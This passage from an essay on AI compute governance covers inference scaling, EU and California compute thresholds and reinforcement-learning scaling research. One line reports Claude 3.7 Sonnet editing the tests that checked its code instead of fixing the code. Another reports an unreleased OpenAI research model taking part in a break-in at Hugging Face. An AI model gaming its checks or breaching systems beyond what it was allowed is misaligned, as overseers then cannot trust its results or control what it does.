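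Amodei answers that a delay could be enough. AI systems can eventually help build better ones, so he thinks a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Anthropic's agents make that more plausible than it was when he wrote, but The Decoder also reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company, which more chips don't directly relieve.

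## The view that compute now limits how widely AI can be used more than how capable it is

A country or company with few chips may be able to match a frontier model but unable to run it for many people. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has worked out in most detail when that would happen, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which he published in February 2025 and revised that October for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He was writing about AI governance in general. His argument is conditional, and he doesn't claim that compute has stopped limiting capability.

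If developers put most of their additional compute into inference at deployment, each gain in ability makes answers more expensive, and the supply of chips determines how many people get them. If they put it into inference during training instead, the gains end up in the model's parameters, and the finished model may be as cheap to run as the old one. Compute then mainly limits who can build the best models, which is close to what Amodei argues.

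### When each answer takes more compute

The chips that train a frontier model can run it afterwards. Ord cites an estimate by Amodei that they could run "millions" of copies at once. If they could run one million, using 100 times as much inference per answer would cut that to 10,000, which is the fall to 1% described earlier. The developer could instead keep the million copies and run each at a hundredth of the speed, which would get the same amount of work done in a day. Amodei thought models worked 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

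The 1% overstates the loss, though, because getting the same improvement from pretraining would also make answers more expensive. The appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime:

compute ≈ N × D + later training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in pretraining, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. Developers usually raise N and D by the same factor, so 25 times as much pretraining means about 5 times as many parameters, and each token then takes about 5 times as much compute to produce. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining, so 100 times as much inference is equivalent to about 25 times as much pretraining. With the same inference compute, a model that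 uses 100 times as many tokens per answer can therefore handle only about 5% as many tasks as an equally capable model that had more pretraining.

The effect on price could be larger. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. He supposed that AI able to transform society might need two more such steps. If those steps came from pretraining, a system doing human-level work might cost a dollar an hour to run. If they came from inference, it might cost $10,000 an hour, and hardly anyone would use it at first. AI would then spread as fast as its price fell, instead of arriving all at once at release.

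Governments and safety researchers could study systems while they are still too expensive to deploy widely. Ord suggested that a six-hour demonstration to the UN General Assembly might be worth the money even at a million dollars an hour. He added that nobody knows how far the price will fall.

A copy of a model's parameters is also less valuable when the model needs a lot of compute to answer questions. If training accounts for 99% of the compute behind a model, anyone who downloads or steals the parameters avoids nearly all of it. If answering questions accounts for 99%, they still have to find the chips. Ord calls this "bring your own compute". An open-weight model, or a stolen American one, is therefore less useful to a country short of chips than one would expect from its benchmark scores. A thief with plenty of chips could do more with the parameters, but Ord points out that such a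 thief could have trained a model without stealing anything.

Finally, since developers would rely less on enormous single sites, governments that hoped to find new frontier models by watching the largest data centres would miss more of them. Governments would also lose some influence over AI companies, which now need government help to get huge amounts of power to one site. Ord concludes that chip export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to check who rents their chips will probably do less to control the spread of AI.

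This is only half convincing for export controls because, as with RL on scattered chips, requiring a licence for every advanced chip still limits a country's total compute. Finding chips that have already got past the controls is harder. In the interview, Ord was less pessimistic, and said that governments that know where the chips are might still be able to exert some control.

### Narrow misuse

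A chip shortage restricts people who need many answers much more than people who need only a few. At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million output tokens, using 10 million tokens on each of 100 hard questions would cost $2,200. Ten million tokens is enough for about 300 attempts per question at the longest length DeepSeek allowed in its tests. Using as many tokens per question for a million users who each ask ten questions a day would cost $220 million a day.

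In his October revision, Ord added the risk that, if performance rises with inference, more models could become dangerous when used by someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks. His example is finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Export controls on a country's total compute face the same problem, because a weapons laboratory with first claim on the country's chips would be among the last users affected by a shortage.

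How bad this is depends on the task. Ord expects longer thinking to help most on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Software can test whether a cyberattack works, so attackers may gain a lot from making hundreds of attempts. Much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon is laboratory work, which a model can't check by writing more text.

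He worries most about narrow use by someone powerful. A developer, or the government of the country where it is based, could run the developer's best model with a million times the usual inference on a few chosen problems, and nobody outside would have anything comparable.

### Long thinking inside training

Developers can also use the extra inference before they release a model. The simplest way is to have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and add them to the pretraining text for the next base model. This could help if larger pretraining runs have disappointed because good text is scarce. Ord notes that the web has about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4's pretraining used, but court documents show that Meta trained on LibGen, a Russian collection of copyrighted books, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level otherwise. If synthetic text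 makes up for the shortage, developers can go back to enlarging pretraining, and large training clusters matter as much as before.

Repeating the step many times might do more. Ord's example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It started with a network that evaluated positions without searching ahead. The program then used the network to guide a search through possible moves. The search ran the network thousands of times and chose better moves than the network could alone, but far more slowly. DeepMind had the network and search together play 25,000 games against themselves, then trained the network to predict the resulting moves without searching. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated.

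After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Applied to language models, the same method would train a new model to give immediately the answers that a reasoning model reaches by thinking at length. The new model would then think at length to produce answers for the next round. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run, so progress could speed up a good deal.

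This approach may not work. Ord warns that the gains could run out early, or that each round could need a larger model or take too long. Most written work also lacks the clear result that a game of Go has. Even in Go, AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of only 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a professional player but 2,130 points below the same network with search. Distillation had passed on a lot of skill, but the best play still needed the slow search every time. If language models turn out the same way, their best answers will still need a lot of compute even after many rounds.

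In October 2025 Ord wrote that no laboratory had been seen to make the idea work for language models, and he counted this against it. The evidence is weak, because he also expects that outsiders might not see such a success. Inference of this kind counts towards the EU's threshold, but he says the resulting duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore go through many rounds without triggering those duties if it kept the results in-house.

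The law may be stricter than Ord thought. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company only uses internally. She wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reported that a research model it had never released had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Ord proposes that companies disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them soon. He also thinks the problem strengthens the case for regulating the company instead of each model.

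### Laws that count training compute

The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models "with systemic risk". California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, together with the developer's revenue, to decide which firms must meet its transparency rules. Biden's executive order, since rescinded, used the same compute figure as SB 53.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. His rule of thumb gives nearly the same result, about 10^26.8. He told 80,000 Hours that such thresholds regulate an object, while the danger now depends on what someone does with it. He compares them to a law that restricts automatic weapons but not other guns. Regulators couldn't easily add up inference compute instead, because a single user running a model at a million times the normal level uses only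 as much compute as a million ordinary users, which is still small next to the original training.

The law accounts better for inference during training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, with several exemptions and an allowed error of up to 30%.

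| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | No |
| Training a stronger model whose outputs then teach this one | No |
| Training a separate model to score attempts | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
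| Answering users after release | No |

The annex on counting compute doesn't mention RL, but the compute used for RL almost certainly counts. During RL, a model privately generates text as it attempts tasks, then learns from those attempts. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and says that the compute for all 100 counts. Failed attempts in RL are much like the 90 discarded samples, and the compute used to update the parameters counts in any case.

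The exemption for distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer that trains a new model on a stronger model's private outputs has to count the compute used to produce those outputs, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. If the developer repeated this over many rounds, starting a new model each time, the last model's counted compute could be modest however much went into its predecessors. This would not seem to work for a developer that kept training the same parameters, since under the guidelines it has to count the compute that went into any existing parameters it builds on.

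Even with RL counted in full, R1's total training compute stays well below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining V3, so a company that did the same to someone else's open-weight model could greatly improve its reasoning without taking on a provider's duties.

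Political pressure in Europe is mostly in the other direction. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the label. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission hadn't committed to a change. A higher threshold would spare firms whose models are large but unremarkable, but it would also exempt more smaller models that become powerful when they reason for longer. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

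The question has become more pressing since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed many of its other duties but, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), left the rules for the largest models on schedule.

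One option is to set a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. That would cover R1 but make the rule more complicated. A better option is to test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute. Ord says the AI Act already allows the EU to classify a model by its capabilities, while SB 53 would not allow California to do so. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to take inference into account, but this helps only once a model is within the code's scope.

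### Are the effects large?

Ord's own revision supports the objection that these effects are real but small. In February he wrote that more inference at deployment would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. By October he had softened this to "potentially undermine", and he described stolen and open weights as only "somewhat" less important. He now stressed that models with a lot of training compute also gain from longer thinking, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. He added that gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past that point takes substantial research.

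His evidence that developers are pushing the limit back is that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 was also better trained, so this comparison mixes the effects of training and inference. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the small early models scored between 8% and 13%, while o3 scored 76% with less inference and 88% with more. The extra inference within o3 therefore added 12 points, which is useful but a small part of the improvement.

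The argument about deployment also assumes that the underlying models improve slowly or not at all. In February Ord imagined them staying at about the level of GPT-4, and eight months later at about the level of GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since then, and if larger training runs are part of the reason, his scenario is less realistic than it was.

The arithmetic about copies is also a worst case, because it assumes that every question gets 100 times more inference. Ord points out that users can save long thinking for the problems that need it. If one question in a hundred gets 100 times the usual inference and the rest get the usual amount, the average compute per question about doubles. The same chips then handle about half as many questions, which is a serious loss for a country short of chips but much smaller than 99%.

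Using long thinking selectively does nothing to reduce the risk of narrow misuse, since someone with a hundred questions can use it on all of them. If the gains from longer thinking level off, that limits what such a person can achieve, but only until better base models are available to download.

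## How training compute is divided and how far reinforcement learning scales

Whether large training clusters still matter depends partly on how developers divide their training compute, and on how much each further increase in RL improves their models. When DeepSeek trained R1, RL added little compute to a large pretraining run. By July 2025, at least one American company appeared to be using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At that point, a developer could no longer expand RL many times over with only a small increase in total training compute.

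### The growth of RL up to Grok 4

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). R1-Zero's RL stage already used a larger share, about 10^23 FLOP or 3.75% of V3's pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

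OpenAI increased its RL compute quickly. It said o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released about four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to RL alone. OpenAI's chart includes an early version of o1 that used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). If that figure included pretraining, the model would hardly have been able to do the problems.

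Khatri and colleagues describe a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to its Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart of its models' training compute, which Ord interprets as showing that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

A good reasoning model doesn't always need a large RL stage. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 with around 10^23 FLOP of RL, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP. But Nvidia first trained its model on outputs from R1, and Microsoft trained on outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini. This distillation let both companies skip much of the RL that other developers had already done, so the RL compute they used is a poor guide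 to how much o1 or o3 needed.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, the model OpenAI had released just before it.

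Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling the later training helps at least as much as tripling the pretraining, and it costs an extra $4 million instead of $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so spending $22 million in total could match the performance from spending $202 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

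This explains why OpenAI expanded RL first, but not why it didn't also apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training problems to do so. RL on a larger model takes longer to test because generating each attempt at a problem requires more compute. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming than OpenAI's. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster.

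Scaling up pretraining still seems to have improved models. A personal blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models. It finds that GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scores on that trend or slightly above it. This is a weak test because it applies one company's trend to another company's model. The result does fit Epoch AI's account, in which pretraining still helped but RL was a much cheaper way to get a similar gain.

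Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, including experiments, so its smaller training run, a figure that covers only the final run, doesn't mean that OpenAI needed fewer chips. Projections of OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A rival with enough money for GPT-5's final run might therefore still be unable to afford the experiments that preceded it.

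Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Training after pretraining was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and OpenAI was adding many chips. Epoch AI also gave reasons why it might be wrong, including shortages of good pretraining text and RL tasks.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to AFP. Its release doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, since more pretraining, more RL or better methods could each produce a stronger model. Other evidence from 2026 is also ambiguous. Todd suggested that Anthropic's Mythos owed its jump in ability to an unusually large increase in training compute. That would fit a return to bigger runs, but the extra compute could have gone into pretraining, RL or both.

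### Most of the chips in an RL run are doing inference

Khatri and colleagues' standard RL run used 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 to generate attempts at mathematics problems and 16 to update the model. For each update, the 64 chips produced 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, 768 in total, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. Software checked the final answers, and the other 16 chips then adjusted the model's parameters and sent the new version back to the 64.

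Generating takes so many chips because the model writes one token at a time but can learn from all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. To keep chips from sitting idle, the researchers let the generating chips switch to new parameters in the middle of an attempt, and made the updating chips wait if they got eight updates ahead. This setup needed less compute to reach nearly the same final score as the usual one, in which generating and updating take turns.

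*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a newsletter from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, lists further demands for inference. Models make from a few to hundreds of attempts at each question. Where no program can check an answer, as with writing or medical advice, a second model grades it against written criteria. A better grader gives a more useful score but takes more compute, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) therefore counts scoring as part of the RL budget, alongside generating and updating. Tasks that involve using software also need ordinary processors to run that software, and the AI chips sit idle when it responds slowly.

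If a developer divides its training chips' time equally between pretraining and RL, and four-fifths of the RL time goes to generating attempts, then about 40% of its training chip time is inference, which doesn't have to run in one large training cluster. The four-fifths figure comes from a model with 8 billion parameters working on mathematics, so the share could be quite different for a frontier model. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory already generates training data on serving chips when few users are online. Developers have to buy enough serving chips for the busiest hours, so this extra compute costs them little. A company with many customers has a larger serving fleet, and so more idle chip time to use for training.

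Chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text for RL than they do in pretraining, so a count of FLOP understates how much of a developer's fleet RL occupies.

### Why cheap growth couldn't last

Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that RL compute could grow much faster than total training compute only while it was a small part of the total. The largest training runs then used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that figure was growing about fourfold a year. RL stages used perhaps 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP and were growing about tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, so the ratio between the two was shrinking by a factor of about 250 a year.

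A developer that started at 10^23 FLOP was 1,000 times below the frontier. If that gap shrank 250-fold a year, it would close in 15 months, or in 10 months for a developer that started at 10^24. If each tenfold increase took five months instead of four, closing the gap would take 20 and 13 months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, the gap would close between late 2025 and autumn 2026 in all four cases. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as total training compute, unless developers cut pretraining to make room for it.

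Ord shows how this affects the compute needed for the next increase. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and assumes it stays constant.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 82% |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |

The first row may roughly describe OpenAI's position between o1 and o3, and the last describes the next step for a developer that has reached Grok 4's proportions. A company with R1's budget could easily pay for the first step. The last step requires several times the compute of the original pretraining run, so only a developer with a very large fleet of chips can take it.

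This supports Amodei's prediction that the period in which several companies could make similar reasoning models cheaply would be short. It doesn't yet show that the expensive steps are worth taking. When Epoch AI made the argument, it said it knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training, though researchers have since done some.

### Diminishing gains within one run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how scores rise as RL continues. They did most of their tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. Scores on these problems followed an S-shaped curve:

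R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the share the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their longest run, the researchers found a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours, a B of 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the model had made 1 / 1.075, or 93%, of its eventual gain. The table repeats this calculation for successive doublings of compute.

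| GPU-hours | Share of total possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% | |
| 12,500 | 56% | 28 points |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 points |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 points |
| 200,000 | 99% | 2 points |

The researchers stopped at 100,000 GPU-hours, so the last row is a projection. The earlier rows are more reliable, because a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. The power law that researchers use for pretraining did much worse when fitted to the same early part of the run, predicting that the model would eventually get every problem right.

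Changing the training method can help more than doubling the compute. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raised the model's score by at most about three percentage points. In one of the team's earlier tests, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. That change made little difference once the team had adopted its other improvements, so gains from method don't simply add up. But finding them took most of the study's compute, since the longest run used less than a quarter of the total.

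The ceiling applies only to one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 71% and passed the small model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the small model's ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, though the model then needed more than four times as many GPU-hours to reach half of its total gain. A developer can therefore raise the ceiling by improving the base model or letting the model think for longer, both of which take more compute.

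### What else has to grow

Several papers from 2026 examine what else a developer should increase along with RL compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget of attempts between more problems per update, more attempts per problem, and more updates. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

With a small budget, few attempts per problem and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose, then levelled off. In one set of tests, raising the number of attempts above 512, to as many as 2,048, brought no improvement. The extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare correct solutions on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that this levelling off is expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed. They compare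 it to pretraining, where a larger model also needs more text.

The result is mildly encouraging for a country with scattered chips. Separate machines can make many attempts at a problem at once, but updates have to happen in sequence, so the best use of a growing budget shifts towards more attempts, up to a point.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to show in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the quality of the base model also matters. Varying both pretraining and RL for a large language model would be far too expensive, so they pretrained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games. They then ran RL on puzzles from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move.

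Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining scored higher after RL, and models that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. With small budgets, it was best to spend almost all compute on pretraining. The best share for RL rose as budgets grew, from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million, according to a formula fitted to the results. Pretraining compute also kept growing, because the total budget grew much faster than RL's share.

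RL and pretraining also improved models in different ways. RL made a model much more likely to solve a puzzle on its first try, but did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed. More pretraining often raised that chance further. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened the model's existing preference for correct moves. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

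These budgets were at least 100,000 times smaller than a frontier run, so the 28% isn't a guide to what OpenAI or DeepSeek should do. The link between pretraining and the gains from RL is more likely to carry over. Shen and colleagues found it again in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. If it holds at the frontier, developers that have used up the easy gains from RL have a reason to return to larger pretraining runs, as Epoch AI forecast, and large training clusters will remain important.

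RL also takes much more compute when the base model is weak. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is only 1.6%, compared with 93% at R1-Zero's starting rate. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem with a 0.1% success rate may need at least 10,000 attempts before RL is stable.

To address this, they gave a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, several worked solutions to each problem before RL and more attempts during it. Its score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 24.7% to 40.7%. When they gave it only one solution per problem and then applied the RL recipe from Khatri and colleagues, it scored 19.1%, below its starting score. Many of the worked solutions came from a model 64 times its size, so the small model's training depended partly on the larger model's compute. The small model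 also barely improved on general reasoning puzzles outside mathematics.

Developers also need more problems to train on, and Epoch AI warned that suitable ones may run out. Patel and AJ describe an RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen3 that used fewer than 4,000 questions, but finding them took a lot of filtering and repeated inference. Each question had to be new to the model and hard without being impossible, and the set had to cover a broad mix of subjects. American laboratories also pay people with doctorates to write such questions.

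Longer tasks make reinforcement learning (RL) harder to scale. If an agent works for several hours and gets a single score at the end, each attempt uses more compute and the model learns less from each step. Tasks must also be designed to prevent cheating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests that checked its code instead of fixing the code. If a developer has plenty of chips but few good tasks, more RL may therefore teach its model to cheat.

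These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics or chess. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found an irregularity even in simple video games, which led them to argue in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that no scaling law will hold for every kind of RL task.

### Ord's estimate of what RL buys

In October 2025, Ord estimated how much RL improves a model compared with letting it think for longer. He started from the chart OpenAI published with o1, which has one panel for RL and one for inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both were logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%.

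The line for RL is about half as steep as the line for inference, so a hundredfold increase in RL compute improves the score as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to about a threefold increase in inference compute (the square root of 10 is 3.2). OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which matches his rule for a tenfold difference in RL compute.

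He then estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the step between one GPT generation and the next, gives about the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in inference. Under his rule, matching that would take a millionfold increase in RL. He thought developers had already achieved roughly that increase while at most doubling the total cost of training, because RL began from almost nothing. A second millionfold increase would be impossible. For Grok 4, he calculated that it would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

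Ord concluded that developers might be able to increase RL compute tenfold cheaply only once more, and that most further gains from compute would then have to come from inference. If he is right, the best models will improve less as training compute grows, and a shortage of chips will increasingly limit how many people can use them.

The evidence for the threefold rule is thin and comes mostly from one company's charts for one kind of mathematics test. Ord also noticed that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on programming and science questions, but he had to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. The millionfold figure is even less certain, because it comes from multiplying two rough estimates. If each tenfold increase in inference were worth a 32-fold increase in RL instead of a hundredfold one, it would fall to about 32,000.

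The rate also seems to vary a great deal between models. In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, the model went from 20% to 80% of its total gain with a fivefold increase in compute, then reached its ceiling. These percentages are shares of the total gain, not test scores. The run shows that a model can improve steeply for a short time, so a slope measured over one stretch may not hold for the next.

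Critics objected that Ord's estimate treats inference and RL as interchangeable, when the gains from inference flatten at a level that depends on training. GPT-4 given a huge amount of time to think doesn't catch up with GPT-5. RL raises that level, so its value can't be measured only by how much inference it saves. Ord largely accepted that RL lets models make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one early example. He replied that this supports his argument, because if most of the benefit comes from longer thinking, developers have to supply the extra compute again for every answer. His critics expect the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last one, by letting models do longer and more valuable tasks. Neither side had data on what such an increase would do.

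The two sides also disagreed about why RL scales poorly. Ord suggested that a model learns very little from a single right-or-wrong signal at the end of a long attempt, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. One critic pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't explain the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, the curve would shift to the right but rise just as steeply.

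A handicap that grows during training would flatten the curve, and attempts get longer as models learn. R1-Zero's average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 updates. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. That alone could halve the slope. A developer could avoid this by capping the length of attempts, but Khatri and colleagues' tests with longer attempts suggest that a cap also lowers the final score.

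A shortage of good problems may be another temporary cause of the shallow slope. While RL was cheap, developers could add compute much more easily than good new problems, so models practised on the same ones repeatedly. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on problems, which should make the slope somewhat steeper. The critic who raised this guessed that matching a tenfold increase in pretraining would take 30 to 100 times as much RL, compared with about 1,000 times on Ord's figures. The 2026 studies support the reasoning behind this guess, since they found that returns flatten when the model and the problems stay fixed.

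Ord's comparison also covers only abilities that more pretraining and more RL can both improve. Some skills, such as working through a long task in a particular piece of software, barely appear in pretraining text. A developer that wants those skills may give RL a growing share of its chips even if raising a mathematics score through RL takes a lot of compute. Each new skill needs its own tasks and attempts, so a developer with fewer chips would have to choose which skills to teach.

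## Whether longer thinking can stand in for a larger or better-trained model

A developer that can't afford a bigger training run can still let its model use more inference on each task. This sometimes lets the model match a stronger one, mostly on problems with checkable answers and when the stronger model isn't using much thinking itself. If it worked on most tasks, restricting training compute would achieve little. But the weaker model usually needs several times as many tokens, and extra thinking tends to help the stronger model more on hard problems.

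### Three ways to spend inference on a task

The most familiar way for a model to think longer is to write a longer chain of thought. Models learn to do this through RL, and they learn it best on problems with right answers. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that people who compared answers side by side strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

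Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on many benchmarks and found essentially no gain on about 10% of them. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing a photo's location. The share of real work that gains nothing is probably higher than 10%, because benchmarks mostly test tasks that are easy to grade. However, several reasoning models beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

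A second way is to make many attempts and pick one. On the 2024 AIME, the competition for school students, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and having a separate scoring model choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, voting among 64 answers raised the score by less than a point, from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the biology score fell slightly. Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. If the model makes the same mistake in most attempts, which can easily happen when there are only a few options, voting selects that mistake. There is also no obvious way to apply voting to essays.

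If a program can check each attempt, only one attempt has to succeed. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. The model wrote many candidates for each problem, and OpenAI's system scored 213 points by choosing 50 of them with test cases and a scoring model. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The contest's grader checked the submissions, but most programming work doesn't come with a grader, so someone has to write the tests.

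The third way is to use agents, which spread inference over many steps. Each step can bring new information, such as an error message from a failed program, and this feedback partly replaces a checker. Epoch AI gives video editing as a case where this feedback is missing, because judging a single editing decision is slow and expensive. An agent could make hundreds of cuts without finding out that an early one was wrong.

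### OpenAI's two curves of September 2024

OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and one against thinking compute, which Ord later used to estimate the gains from RL. Both show the score from a single attempt per problem, so the second chart measures the effect of longer thinking, not of voting among several answers. A hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, nearly twice the gain from a hundredfold increase in RL compute.

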